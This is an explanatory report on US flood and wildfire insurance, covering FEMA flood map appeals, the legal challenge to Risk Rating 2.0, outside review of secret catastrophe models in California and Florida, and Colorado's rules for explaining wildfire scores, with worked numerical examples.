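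FEMA's own updates often enlarge the zone. The September 2026 figures in Insurance Journal, from the property data company Cotality, include 2,344 properties newly in the zone in Escambia County, Florida, and 678 in Pender County, North Carolina. Cotality counted only additions. Its figures are compatible with those of Lea and Pralle, who studied changes made after FEMA had proposed a map. FEMA may add buildings with a new study, and later changes may take some of them out again.

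### What technical grounds leave out

The case for technical appeals is that they keep politics out. A mayor cannot get a lower flood level by citing public opposition. The rules also guard against bad arguments by requiring engineers to certify the data and appellants to list every location where the new analysis gives a different level from FEMA's, including places where it is higher.

Even valid technical appeals can bias a flood map, because they correct only the errors that someone looks for. Suppose FEMA's flood level is wrong by a foot at 100 places, too high at half of them and too low at the other half. Towns hire engineers, who find and correct 20 of the levels that are too high and one that is too low. The map now has 79 errors instead of 100, but 30 of those levels are too high and 49 are too low, so on balance it understates the danger.

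Owners have more reason to appeal a flood level that is too high than one that is too low, though the actual imbalance in appeals is unknown. An owner who proves that the level is too low must then buy insurance, and the house may lose value. Only owners and tenants who believe the proposal harms their property rights can appeal, which excludes future buyers and the taxpayers who help pay for disaster relief. An environmental group without property in the area can comment but cannot appeal. A tenant could argue that an understated level is harmful, but few tenants would pay for a flood study to do so.

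The cost of a technical study also limits which communities can appeal. The City of Boston hired an independent consultant to study its 2013 preliminary maps before it appealed. New York had a resiliency office and had received more than $1.3 million in FEMA grants under a mapping partnership, according to FEMA's *NYC Appeals Period Ending for Regulatory Flood Insurance Studies*. A small town has 90 days to find an engineer who can rerun a river model. A community may combine its owners' appeals, so one study can serve a whole neighbourhood, but the community must still be able to afford that study.

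Politics can also affect when new maps take effect. NOTUS's *New Flood Maps Could Prevent Deadly Disasters. Politics Pose a Roadblock* described residents as the main obstacle to new maps. Key West appealed in May 2021, and when NOTUS published its report in 2025, the city's maps were still based on studies more than 30 years old. An appeal can therefore benefit owners even if it eventually fails, because the old map usually stays in force while FEMA considers the appeal.

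Some of North Carolina's flood maps are out of date, even though the state government runs its own flood mapping. NOTUS found that the latest maps for four western counties where Hurricane Helene devastated communities dated from 2007 to 2010. It did not establish whether appeals, lack of money or something else had delayed new ones.

Maps that understate risk do harm because people assume that property outside the flood zone is safe. Experts told ABC News in *FEMA flood maps cause 'misunderstanding' among some homeowners, leaving millions without insurance* (2026) that millions of owners who could be flooded have declined to buy insurance because they misunderstand the maps. An owner wrongly placed inside the zone will probably notice paying for insurance that the law should not have required, but one wrongly left out may notice nothing until the house floods.

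FEMA therefore has to look for understated flood levels itself. Federal law requires it to assess every five years whether flood maps need revising, and a new study can raise levels as well as lower them. FEMA's monthly *Notice to Congress* (2025) lists the studies the agency expects to release next. Outside experts can also examine the model earlier. For the New York restudy, FEMA set up an advisory panel of specialists and local stakeholders, which met four times between April and October 2021 to review the new surge methods. FEMA had not yet drawn the new zones, so the panel could judge the methods without knowing which streets the zones would include.

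## Challenging a rating method instead of one premium

Since October 2021, FEMA has priced federal flood insurance by a method called Risk Rating 2.0, which does not use flood zones, so a map appeal that moves a house out of a flood zone does not by itself change the premium. An owner can correct an input error, such as the wrong height for the lowest floor, but this changes only one premium. A challenge to the method concerns the models and rules that turn such facts into prices, so it affects every policy.

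Ten states and dozens of Louisiana local bodies challenged FEMA's rating method in June 2023, in *Louisiana v. Mayorkas*. The court has decided who may sue and whether FEMA may keep using the method during the case, but by August 2026 it had not ruled on whether the method is lawful.

### How Risk Rating 2.0 sets a premium

The old method, which dated from the 1970s, relied on the flood zone and the building's foundation and elevation. It considered only river and coastal flooding, according to *Flooding the Zone*, a 2025 law journal article by Caudle, Dowler and Hornstein. It therefore left out flooding caused by heavy rain away from rivers and coasts.

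Risk Rating 2.0 first uses catastrophe models to simulate many kinds of flood, including those caused by heavy rain, and estimate the average annual loss. FEMA uses that estimate to help set the total it must collect from all policies. It then divides the total among properties according to features such as distance from water, ground elevation, foundation type, height of the lowest floor, past claims and rebuilding cost. The data come from FEMA, other government agencies and private companies.

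A 2014 law caps yearly premium increases at 18 per cent for main homes and 25 per cent for businesses and second homes. New policies start at the full price. InsuranceNewsNet's *Louisiana's challenge to new flood insurance rates can move forward, judge rules* cites 2023 projections of an average increase of 134 per cent for a single-family home in Louisiana. An increase of that size would raise a $1,000 premium on a main home to $2,340. Under the 18 per cent cap, the premium would reach that full price at the sixth renewal if the full price stayed the same.

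| Renewal | Premium |
|---|---|
| Before the change | $1,000 |
| First | $1,180 |
| Second | $1,392 |
| Third | $1,643 |
| Fourth | $1,939 |
| Fifth | $2,288 |
| Sixth | $2,340 |

The cap slows the increase without lowering the final price. In the worst-hit ZIP code, in Plaquemines Parish, the average projected increase was 1,098 per cent, and a premium would take about 15 years to rise that much under the cap. The State of Louisiana (2023) and the other plaintiffs alleged in their complaint that some premiums would rise tenfold or more within a decade. That overstates the increase for existing policies, because ten annual increases of 18 per cent multiply a premium by 5.2, and ten of 25 per cent by 9.3.

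The government's figures are misleading in the other direction. The Department of Homeland Security's main brief, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2023), reported that 19 per cent of premiums had fallen, 70 per cent had risen by less than $10 a month, 8 per cent by $10 to $20, and 3 per cent by more. These appear to be one-year changes. The $1,000 premium rises by $15 a month at the first renewal, so it would count as a modest increase even though it will more than double. Under the 18 per cent cap, a $600 premium cannot rise by more than $9 a month in the first year, however high its full price.

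### Observed floods and working levees

The states called the new method a "bait and switch", alleging that FEMA had persuaded communities to adopt building rules and pay for flood defences by promising affordable insurance, and had then withdrawn the promise. Their main scientific complaint was that the method ignores real floods and effective levees in favour of hypothetical floods. They said FEMA had raised premiums even in places that had never flooded, and one levee district said the method "can't even predict the past". Lafourche Parish's *Declaration of Lawsuit* (2023) described the parish's average annual flood damage as minimal because of its levee and drainage projects.

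The government replied that past losses alone don't fully capture risk because conditions change. It also pointed to discounts for owners who take precautions and for communities with strict floodplain rules. David Maurstad, a senior FEMA official, said in a sworn statement that the new method recognises a wider range of levees than the old one (Maurstad, 2023, *Declaration of David I. Maurstad*). The states also objected to pricing in future climate change, but the government answered that the method leaves it out because each policy lasts only a year.

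The absence of past floods, like the absence of past fires on a lot, is weak evidence about a rare event, because houses behind a levee may stay dry for decades and then all flood together. But FEMA could test the levee district's claim by simulating a past hurricane with the levees as they stood at the time. If the model predicted flooding on streets that the levees had kept dry, the states would have good evidence of a model error.

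Past floods can also justify a higher premium. The states cited Russell Hebert, a policyholder whose premium was rising from $3,289 to $5,611 a year. The government pointed out that Hebert had received $386,331 for five floods between 1985 and 2008. Even spread over the 38 years to 2023, and assuming no later claims, those payments average about $10,000 a year. If FEMA priced Hebert's policy on observed floods, as the states wanted, $5,611 would be too low.

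### Authority, secrecy and public comment

The two sides emphasised different parts of the National Flood Insurance Act. The Act requires FEMA to estimate rates using accepted actuarial principles, so that premiums reflect expected losses. It also allows lower rates, consistent with the aim of making insurance available at "reasonable rates". The states argued that the new premiums were unaffordable and therefore unlawful. The government answered that Congress had ordered FEMA to phase out subsidies and had set the limit on yearly increases.

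The statute's wording weakens the government's claim that FEMA has little power to consider affordability. But the statute only permits FEMA to charge less and doesn't require it to, and the later laws on subsidies narrow whatever freedom it has.

The states complained that FEMA had disclosed only general summaries and the resulting premiums. A policyholder learned the next year's premium from the renewal notice, but saw the full price only after renewing. In the example above, the owner would agree to pay $1,180 and then discover that the premium was set to rise to $2,340. One policyholder said she might not have renewed if she had known.

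The government replied that FEMA had held more than 1,500 meetings and other exchanges about the method, and had published data sets and worksheets for calculating premiums. The statute requires FEMA to make information available only "from time to time". A worksheet helps an owner check the arithmetic, but not the modelling behind its numbers. St. Charles Parish sued separately to obtain the risk model used to price its residents' policies. *La. Parish Sues FEMA Over Flood Insurance Rates* (Florida Realtors, 2023) reports that FEMA invoked a trade-secret exemption in that dispute and appeared to refer to its contract with Milliman, an actuarial firm it had paid nearly $11 million.

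The states also argued that FEMA should have published the method as a proposed rule and invited comments, as federal agencies must do for rules that create new legal obligations. The government's best answer was that in 2012 Congress removed the requirement to set these rates by regulation. The government also argued that skipping the comment period did no harm because the states had not identified any comment they would have made. That argument is less convincing, since it is hard to write a specific comment on a model without seeing its data.

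The plaintiffs also claimed that the federal government was coercing communities by changing the terms of a programme they could not realistically leave. The government relied on *Adolph v. FEMA* (1988), in which the federal appeals court for the region held that participation is voluntary. That is a strong legal answer, but residents of a parish that left would lose access to federal flood insurance.

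### Who could sue

A federal court can consider whether a rating method is lawful only if a plaintiff has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. On March 28, 2024, Judge Darrel Papillion ruled on standing and on the states' request to suspend the method. The Climate Litigation Database's *Louisiana v. Mayorkas* summarises the ruling.

The judge found that the states could not sue over interference with their sovereign powers or on behalf of their residents. Lost tax revenue and past spending on flood protection did not give them standing either. The judge did find standing based on a less direct argument that if premiums rise, some homeowners will drop insurance they are legally required to carry. After a flood, the state may then have to repay FEMA for aid those homeowners received, and its own rebuilding costs will be higher.

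According to the complaint, the number of policies fell from 5 million to under 4.7 million after the method took effect. It was 4.5 million by August 2026, according to *Trump administration fights Republican effort to lower flood insurance costs* (Frank, 2026). The decline is consistent with the states' argument but does not show that the new prices caused it. At this stage the states needed only a plausible allegation, and the government can contest the evidence later.

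The Louisiana parishes of St. Tammany, Livingston and Washington had a simpler case because they held federal flood policies themselves and their premiums had gone up. Ordinary policyholders could presumably show the same kind of injury, but few could afford a lawsuit of this size to save a few hundred dollars a year.

The judge dismissed the other local plaintiffs, including Lafourche Parish and the levee districts, which probably know most about how well the levees work. The environmental-review claim also failed, because the plaintiffs alleged only economic harm. The other claims survived, so the states and the three parishes could keep arguing that the method was unlawful.

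### Why the new prices stayed in force

The states had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the method until the court decided the case. They wanted FEMA to return to the old rates until it had fixed the new ones, according to L'Observateur's *AG Jeff Landry files federal lawsuit over FEMA flood insurance*. FEMA said it had already disabled the old rating system, according to Downey Brand's *Hello Again from NAFSMA*.

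Judge Papillion refused the injunction because one parish had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm before trial, and the other plaintiffs had not shown that any such harm outweighed the disruption to FEMA and the public. CBS News' *Judge rejects blocking flood insurance changes* quotes the judge's conclusion that, for now, a stable insurance programme mattered more to the public than the need for agencies to follow the law. The judge did not decide whether the states were likely to win.

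Both sides could therefore claim some success. In *Statement from Attorney General Liz Murrill*, the Louisiana Attorney General said the judge had recognised the irreparable harm the rates were causing. That overstates the ruling, because the judge found that no plaintiff had shown enough harm to justify an injunction.

The states also waited to sue until more than four years after FEMA announced the method and 20 months after the agency first used it. By then, the method applied to every policy. If the states had sued earlier, they would have had less information about prices, but the old system would have been easier to keep.

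The delay also matters because most of the premium increase would take effect before a final judgment. If the $1,000 premium in the example began rising in April 2022, it would have reached $2,288 by April 2026.

In late July 2026, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. The Trump administration was thus opposing ten Republican attorneys general to defend a method that the Biden administration had introduced. According to Frank, the department noted in its filing that a council President Trump had set up to review FEMA had recommended in May that the agency keep using the method. Four of the council's 12 members came from states that were suing. Both sides were due to submit further briefs in November.

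### What a court can review in a model

A judge can examine a rating method on four main grounds without recalculating a single premium. The examples are hypothetical.

| Ground | What the judge asks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Does the statute allow this way of setting prices? | FEMA raises the premium on an existing main-home policy by 30 per cent in one year |
| Procedure | Did the agency take the steps the law requires? | FEMA never consults state flood agencies, although the statute requires it |
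| Reasons | Did the agency explain its choices and deal with important evidence? | FEMA knows that a levee works but prices the houses behind it as if it did not exist, without saying why |
| Record | Did the data and assumptions before the agency support its choice? | FEMA defends a price factor with a study it obtained only after adopting the factor |

As in property tax cases, judges have the most freedom on questions of law, which here mainly concern authority and procedure. They defer more on technical choices because Congress gave FEMA the job of setting rates, and because two competent engineers can disagree about how a levee will fail. Judges have no special skill in choosing between the engineers' estimates, and the lawsuit, unlike a flood map appeal, has no panel of hydrologists to settle the disagreement.

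Support from outside FEMA makes the method harder to call arbitrary. The government cited a 2023 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the method made rates more actuarially sound. This supports the overall approach but does not establish whether the method treats a particular group of leveed parishes correctly.

Courts do not always defer to an agency's explanation. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence did not match it. The states similarly accused FEMA of secretly using premiums to drive people out of flood-prone areas. Their motion relied on a FEMA web page about voluntary relocation, which was weak evidence because it was dated more than a year after the new prices began and did not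 mention them.

The administrative record may prove more important, because courts normally judge an agency's decision on the material it had at the time. The government used this rule to object to the states' sworn statements about unaffordable premiums, yet it asked the judge to consider Maurstad's statement, written for the lawsuit in 2023. It argued that the statement explained a record that FEMA might need eight more months to assemble. Courts accept such explanations, but documents from 2021 would be better evidence of what FEMA considered then. If the record lacks the commercial models' code and data, the judge can assess FEMA's reasons for trusting the models but not the models themselves.

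### Whether a win would lower premiums

A court that finds an agency decision arbitrary often cancels it and sends the matter back to the agency. In *Louisiana State v. United States Army Corps of Engineers et al* (2015), another judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana did this with a demand that Louisiana help pay for a canal closure and ecosystem restoration. The state then did not have to pay unless the Corps made a new, lawful decision. Cancelling a rating method is more complicated because FEMA would still need some way to price 4.5 million policies.

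The result would depend on which claim succeeded. If FEMA had only failed to explain itself or invite comments, it could provide the explanation or take comments, then adopt the same prices again. If it had wrongly ignored levees, it would have to recalculate premiums in the areas behind them, and some would probably fall.

The government also argued that striking down the property-specific factors would not reduce the total FEMA has to collect. Suppose FEMA needs $200,000 from 100 policies and charges 50 high-risk owners $3,000 each and 50 low-risk owners $1,000 each. If it could no longer distinguish between them, every owner would pay $2,000. The high-risk owners would each save $1,000, and the low-risk owners would pay twice as much.

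This argument depends on the court upholding the catastrophe models. If the states' challenge to those models also succeeded, FEMA might have to lower its estimate of total losses. But the programme already owed $20.5 billion when the government filed its brief, so lower premiums would probably mean more borrowing or a larger bill for taxpayers.

Premiums were also rising under the old method, by an average of just over 11 per cent a year nationwide, according to FEMA's *NFIP Louisiana Rate Analysis Comparison* (2025). At that rate, a $1,000 premium would reach about $2,300 in eight years. Some high-risk owners would have paid far more under the old method than under Risk Rating 2.0, which limits the premium for a single-family main home to $12,125. The old method had no upper limit and could produce premiums as high as $55,000.

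Income-based assistance would address the states' complaint about affordability more directly than a new rating method would. FEMA proposed such assistance in three successive budgets, and the Government Accountability Office recommended it, but Congress would have to pass a law to create it.

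## Outside inspection of secret catastrophe models

FEMA published worksheets for calculating flood premiums but did not disclose how the commercial catastrophe models behind those premiums work. Private insurers use similar models to price wildfire and hurricane coverage, usually bought from companies that treat the code and much of the data as trade secrets. California and Florida both let some outsiders inspect such models, but the states differ in who may inspect them, what the inspectors test and how much the public learns.

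### Four degrees of access

If a wildfire model wrongly treats irrigated orchards as dry brush, the chance that someone outside the company will find the error depends on what they can inspect.

| Degree of access | What an outsider gets | How the orchard error could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Published code | The program and, ideally, its data | Anyone with the skill can run the model on an orchard and publish the result |
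| Inspection under a confidentiality agreement | A supervised look at the workings | An inspector who thinks of checking orchards can tell the regulator, but not the public |
| Documents with test results | A description of the method and figures on its performance | The error shows up only if the tests report farmland separately |
| Summaries | A general account and the resulting prices | Orchard owners may suspect an error but cannot prove it |

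Cook County gives the first degree of access by publishing its property tax model. Code without data is less useful, because an outsider could see how the program treats brush but not whether it had recorded an orchard as brush.

Running a model can be more informative than reading its code. Someone who cannot follow the code can enter the same house twice, once with a wooden roof and once with a metal one, and see how much the predicted loss changes.

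### How simulated fires become an average loss

A modeler can also calculate the average annual loss by multiplying the insurer's payment for each simulated disaster by the disaster's yearly chance of happening, then adding up the results. Suppose only three kinds of fire could reach the imaginary timber house, which is insured for $500,000 with a $10,000 deductible.

| Fire | Chance in any year | Share of house destroyed | Insurer pays | Chance × payment |
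|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass fire | 1% | 4% | $10,000 | $100 |
| Forest fire | 0.3% | 40% | $190,000 | $570 |
| Firestorm in high wind | 0.1% | 90% | $440,000 | $440 |
| Average annual loss | | | | $1,110 |

If a forest fire destroys 40 per cent of a $500,000 house, the loss is $200,000, and the insurer pays that amount less the deductible. A catastrophe model repeats this calculation for thousands of simulated fires and every insured building.

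Some assumptions matter much more than others:

| Change to the model | Average annual loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Grass fire twice as likely | $1,210 | 9% |
| Forest fire destroys 60% of the house instead of 40% | $1,410 | 27% |
| Firestorm twice as likely | $1,550 | 40% |
| Both of the last two changes | $1,850 | 67% |

The grass fire is the most common of the three but affects the result least. The result depends mainly on how often the rare fires occur and how badly they damage a house, which are the hardest things to check. The house would probably go fifty years without a firestorm whether the yearly chance was 0.1 per cent or 0.2 per cent. Statewide records cover many more houses, but one firestorm can burn thousands of them at once, so the records provide fewer independent tests than the number of houses suggests.

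An owner who sees only the premium cannot tell whether it rests on $1,110 or $1,850, or which assumption makes the difference.

### California's 2024 rule

California voters adopted Proposition 103 in 1988. It made the state's insurance commissioner an elected official and gave consumer groups a right to take part in decisions about rates. Harvey Rosenfield, who wrote the proposition, founded Consumer Watchdog, the group that has led the opposition to secret models.

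Until the end of 2024, California insurers could base rates on catastrophe models only for earthquakes and the fires that follow them. LAist's *California chases the nation's first-ever public catastrophe model for wildfires* reports that California was the last state to let insurers use forward-looking models instead of historical data. To justify the change, the state argued that past losses may not reflect current conditions. In *The California Public Wildfire Model*, the California Department of Insurance notes that 14 of the deadliest and most destructive fires in the state's history have happened since 2017. The California Department of Insurance (2024) also told agents and brokers that the new models could account for mitigation by homeowners and communities, which the old rules did not allow.

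The rule took effect in December 2024, under Commissioner Ricardo Lara. To use the models, insurers had to commit to selling policies in areas with high wildfire risk. Consumer Watchdog's *Broken Promise* describes three options: bringing sales in those areas up to 85 per cent of the insurer's market share elsewhere, increasing them by 5 per cent, or proposing an alternative. An insurer does not have to report whether it has met its commitment until two years after the new rates begin.

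The rule also created a review with an unwieldy name, the Pre-Application Required Information Determination. It works as follows:

1. A modelling company asks the Department to review its model.
2. The Department's model advisor, a new post held by Kara Voss, decides whether to open the review and invites the public to take part.
3. Anyone who wants to take part files a petition, which the advisor may grant or refuse. Participants sign non-disclosure agreements.
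4. Participants explain which information about the model they consider necessary.
5. The Department decides what information an insurer must file when it uses the model to justify its rates.

Section 2648.5 of the California Code of Regulations requires the filed information to show that the model uses established principles and the best available scientific data. The Department therefore also has to consider the model's quality in the last step, though it does not officially find that the model predicts losses correctly.

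The California Department of Insurance (2025) explained that the review is voluntary and can also cover models that divide policyholders into price groups. An insurer that uses a catastrophe model must complete the department's *Catastrophe Model Form* (2026) for each kind of disaster, with details of every model it used.

### The first reviews

Verisk, a data company that supplies insurers, petitioned on January 2, 2025, the first day the Department accepted requests. Mindock (2025) reported in *California regulator approves Verisk cat model for use in ratemaking applications* that the Department cleared Verisk's wildfire model for use in rate applications in late July. Within about a week, the Department had cleared two more models, including one from Moody's.

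Consumer Watchdog asked to join the Verisk review and listed almost twenty issues about the model's data, operation and testing. Voss allowed it to participate. In her letter, published as the California Department of Insurance's *Consumer Watchdog's Petition to Participate and Notice of Intent to Seek Compensation* (2025), she told the group to identify its expert and warned that it would have to explain why the review needed each piece of information. She did not promise that participants could run the model. She also defended the public notice of the review and the advisor's discretion to control it.

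Consumer Watchdog's main objection became that modelling companies could complete the reviews without giving regulators or the public access to their models, so nobody outside the companies could test the rate increases the models would support. The Department describes the same procedure as a "rigorous public review".

Both descriptions are incomplete. Consumer Watchdog took part, so the review was not closed to critics. But a participant bound by a non-disclosure agreement cannot tell policyholders what it found, and one who cannot run the model must rely on the tests the company chooses. In the three-fire example, an inspector might read that the developers had "calibrated the damage function to claims" and still not know whether the function gave 40 or 60 per cent damage for this kind of house.

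The critics have some legal support. In *State Farm v. Garamendi* (2004), California's Supreme Court upheld a rule that made insurers' data for each ZIP code public, although State Farm argued that the data were trade secrets. A catastrophe model is a harder case because it usually belongs to an outside supplier, which can decline to sell it in California if it would have to be made public.

Consumer Watchdog also objected to how the Department made the rule. The Department had relied on a California exemption that frees regulations that set rates from some of the usual checks on rulemaking. In a letter to the office that reviews state regulations, Consumer Watchdog (2024) argued that a procedure for reviewing models does not set a rate, just as rules for filing tax returns do not set a tax. The comparison is persuasive for the review procedure, but less so for the part of the rule that allows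 modelled losses in the rate calculation. The office published the regulation despite the objection.

The group's complaint about conflicts of interest is less convincing. It pointed out that Berkshire Hathaway, which owns insurers, is the largest shareholder in Moody's, and that the investment managers Vanguard and BlackRock hold large stakes in both modelling companies. But large investment managers own part of almost every big American company, so their stakes are weak evidence about any particular model. A simpler worry is that insurers are the modellers' customers, but insurers also have a reason to avoid exaggerated loss estimates. They use models to decide how much risk they can take on, and an estimate that is too high would make them hold more capital than they need.

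### Who pays the outside experts

Inspecting a model takes actuaries and lawyers, so a right to take part is worth little to a group that cannot pay them. Proposition 103 provides compensation for consumer groups that make a "substantial contribution" to a decision.

Consumer Watchdog estimated that it spent around 500 hours on the catastrophe model rule. It submitted nearly 90 pages of comments and testimony, including the only testimony from an actuary working for a consumer group. In May and June 2025 the Department refused to pay for that work and rejected two other compensation requests concerning a related rule on rate applications. Von Kaenel (2025) reported in *Consumer groups sue California to recoup compensation for fire insurance work* that the three requests totaled $324,760. Consumer Watchdog and the Consumer Federation of California Education Foundation sued in July.

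The parties dispute what counts as a contribution. The Department held that the groups had not meaningfully influenced the rules. Consumer Watchdog's *Verified Petition for Writ of Administrative and Traditional Mandate* relies on a 2021 appeal ruling that a contributor does not have to win the argument. It also quotes the Department's decision as faulting Consumer Watchdog for its "sustained opposition" to the rule. If that quotation fairly represents the whole decision, the decision is hard to reconcile with the 2021 ruling, because a critic who opposes a rule throughout may still supply useful evidence.

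The Department's factual argument was stronger. Voss's letter cites an order finding that Consumer Watchdog had twice in recent years told the commissioner nothing new, and a group that repeats what the staff already know contributes little. But on secret models, the group had made specific proposals, including uniform standards, independent scientific advice and access for testing.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the suit by late 2026. The California Department of Insurance's *Total Compensation Awarded to Intervenor* (2026), updated in August, shows no sign that the Department itself paid either group that year.

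The timing of payment is another obstacle to model reviews. A group can request compensation only after the Department has resolved an insurer's rate application that relies on the review. If Consumer Watchdog hired an expert in February 2025 and no insurer filed such an application until the following year, the group would have to pay the expert itself in the meantime and might never be reimbursed.

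### A model that the public can inspect

While private models were under review, Lara sponsored a law to create a public one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 429 on October 10, 2025, according to slides from the California Department of Insurance (2025). The law funds a university centre to develop a wildfire catastrophe model for safety planning, mitigation research and insurance regulation.

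An expert group chaired by California State Polytechnic University, Humboldt, had recommended an open-source design. The bill's author argued that it would help consumers see whether "they are getting a fair deal on insurance", according to a California Legislature analysis. Insurers worried that a public model would underestimate losses, while consumer advocates thought private models overestimated them, LAist reported.

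In March 2026, the Department invited universities to apply by June 22, and it expected to issue the grant in October. It appears not to have announced an award by early December. The contract is worth up to $8.5 million and lasts up to three years, according to Govly, a site that lists government contracts. Cal Poly Humboldt's *Humboldt and California Insurance Commission to Create Nation's First Public Wildfire Catastrophe* notes that an earlier model took five years and millions of dollars. California's private models will therefore probably affect premiums for several years before anyone can compare them with a public one.

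The plan may change sooner under a new insurance commissioner. *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms* (Jergler, 2026) reports that Jane Kim, who won the November 2026 election to succeed Lara, intends to review his reforms and campaigned for more transparency from insurers. Kim has also proposed a compulsory public programme for wildfire cover, with premiums based partly on each home's risk. Such a programme would need its own risk model, so the state would face the same questions about access that insurers face now.

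### Florida's commission

After Hurricane Andrew, Florida's legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995. Its members include specialists in statistics, meteorology, engineering, computing and insurance, and the state's insurance consumer advocate. The commission publishes standards that a hurricane model must meet before insurers can use it to justify rates.

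In Florida, a modelling company submits a long technical document to the commission, which publishes most of it, including test results. A team of experts visits the company, examines in confidence the parts the company considers secret, and checks that the model works as the document describes. The commission then votes on whether the model meets the standards.

Some tests compare the model with history. The simulated hurricanes must strike each part of the coast about as often as real ones have, allowing for the short historical record, and the modelled losses must reasonably match insurers' claims from past storms. Other tests check whether the results make sense. Predicted losses must fall as the deductible rises and must not rise when a house gets stronger construction or storm protection.

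The second kind of test is valuable because anyone can understand a failure. If adding shutters raises the predicted loss, something is wrong with the model, whatever its code looks like. But a model that doubled every loss would still pass, since it would still predict a smaller loss for a house with shutters than for the same house without them. Only the comparison with claims could reveal that error, and it works better where there are many past storms to compare. Wildfire models are harder to check this way, partly because losses depend on fuel, wind and firefighting capacity.

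The commission has not ended disputes over trade secrets. Florida's open-records law is unusually broad, and for a time the state's insurance statute allowed an accepted model as evidence in a rate dispute only if the regulator and the consumer advocate had access to all its assumptions and could disclose them in the proceeding. Modelling companies had reason to resist such disclosure. In 2005 the legislature exempted trade secrets in hurricane models from the open-records law and closed the parts of meetings and rate proceedings that discuss them to the public, including policyholders. Officials could still see the secret material.

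Florida also has a public hurricane model, which a team led by Florida International University developed with state money. The state insurance regulator can compare an insurer's figures with the model's. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, Florida is the only state with a publicly available model for hurricanes and windstorms.

This kind of benchmark is useful even when nobody knows which model is right. Suppose an insurer files an average annual loss of $1,850 for houses like the one in the three-fire example, and a public model gives $1,110. The regulator can ask the insurer to explain the $740 difference. If the chance of a firestorm is twice as high in the private model as in the public one, the regulator can ask for the evidence behind that assumption. Treating the public figure as correct would be a mistake, because the insurer might have better data.

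### How far the case for secrecy goes

Supporters of keeping models secret argue that disclosure would destroy the incentive to build them, and that the public does not need access because expert review can catch the errors.

The first premise is plausible for code and detailed data, because building a model is expensive and a competitor could avoid most of that cost by copying one. But Florida's modellers have accepted the publication of documents and test results for decades and still submit models, so this level of disclosure evidently does not destroy the business. Florida's record is not evidence of what full publication would do, because the state protects the most valuable parts. Cook County's published code is not evidence of this either, because the assessor does not sell valuations.

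A regulator could choose a few hundred imaginary houses, have every company run its model on them, and publish the predicted losses. This would reveal more than documents do. Reporters, academics and consumer groups could see which model raised its predicted losses most for a wooden roof, or which didn't lower them for cleared brush. A fixed sample would also give away far less than unlimited access, which would let a rival reconstruct much of a model by testing millions of houses.

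Florida best supports the claim that expert review is enough. Its inspectors cover several disciplines, work to published standards and can question the developers on site. Still, a list of accepted models does not show how many errors the inspectors missed. A regulator could measure that by asking a company to put a few known faults into a copy of its model and counting how many the inspectors found.

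Oregon's wildfire map gives a reason to expect that outside reviewers will miss some errors, because county planners, rather than the specialists who built the map, noticed the missing orchards and hay meadows. A reviewer in a modelling company's office may understand fire simulation much better than the planners but not think to check for such land uses.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would be too broad. Policyholders may not need the source code, but they need enough information to challenge a rate increase and to judge whether the regulator's review was adequate. Owners also need to know what raised or lowered the result for their own house, and some states require notices for this purpose. The code can stay secret while the test results, the main assumptions and the reviewers' reasons for accepting them are published.

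The commercial argument for secrecy is weak for California's planned public model, because the state will pay for its development in advance. But the Department wants the university centre to support itself after the first contract. If the centre has to raise money by selling insurers access to the model, it too will have a reason to keep part of it secret.

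## Explanation and appeal of a home's wildfire score

An owner needs to know why a home got its score, but doesn't need the model's source code. According to the California Department of Insurance, many people testified at a 2020 hearing and at town halls across the state that their homes or businesses had wildfire scores they had not known about and could not appeal. California regulated these scores in 2022, and Colorado's House Bill 25-1182 followed in July 2026. Both states require insurers to explain a score, but "explanation" can mean three different things.

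### Three kinds of explanation

An insurer can explain how its model works in general, why one home got its score, or what the owner could change to improve it. Suppose the imaginary timber house scores 82 out of 100, and its insurer does not renew policies on homes that score above 80. A notice to the owner might contain this:

| Kind of explanation | Content of the notice |
|---|---|
| How the model works | A higher score means more risk. The model adds points for the region's fire history, nearby trees and brush, slope and roof material, using aerial photographs and elevation maps. |
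| Why this home scored 82 | Region: 30 points. Pines within 100 feet: 22. Slope of 30 per cent: 18. Wood-shingle roof: 12. |
| What would lower the score | Clearing trees and brush within 30 feet: 8 points and $110 a year. Fire-resistant roof: 10 points and $240 a year. |

The owner learns from the general description that the model does not include vents, so installing ember-resistant ones will not change the score, even if they are a sensible precaution.

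An owner who is given the reasons for a score can check the facts behind it. If the ground actually slopes at 10 per cent and the model gives that slope 6 points, the correct score is 70, and the owner can keep the policy without removing any trees.

The list of improvements helps the owner decide what to spend. Clearing alone would lower the score to 74, which is low enough for renewal. A $15,000 roof would take more than 60 years to pay for itself through the lower premium, although it could save the house in a fire.

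A notice that gives only the reasons for a score, or only the improvements that would lower it, can mislead the owner. The slope may be a real reason for a high score, but the owner cannot change it. Clearing the trees would remove 8 points even if the insurer had the slope wrong, so a list of improvements does not help the owner find that mistake.

Real scores rarely add up so neatly, because the benefit of a new roof may depend on how close the nearest pines are.

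Amica's *Wildfires’ Impact on Home Insurance Underwriting in Colorado* explains the company's wildfire scoring in general terms. Amica scores the community and the property on a scale of 1 to 10. The inputs include the distance to past fires, average temperature, the year the home was built, the roofing material, and the slope of the land around both the community and the property. The list is fairly complete, but it doesn't include weights, so an owner can't tell from it which input raised the score.

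### What Colorado insurers must send

Colorado's law covers insurance for homeowners, condominium units and multifamily housing, including the Colorado FAIR Plan, which insures people who cannot find ordinary coverage. Regulation 5-1-28, which fills in the law's details, took effect after the law did, on October 1, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2026). The regulation excludes commercial farm and ranch policies and insurers not admitted to the state's regular market.

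Insurers that use wildfire scores must send a yearly notice containing:

- a plain-language explanation of the score, including a warning that other insurers' models may produce different ones;
- the range of possible scores and the home's position in it;
- the primary features of the property that influenced the score;
- the effect, if any, that each mitigation action could have on the score.

Insurers must give applicants their score within 15 days of a completed application. Existing customers get it with the renewal offer or the notice of nonrenewal. An owner who finishes mitigation work after receiving a score can ask for a revised one, which the insurer must provide within 30 days.

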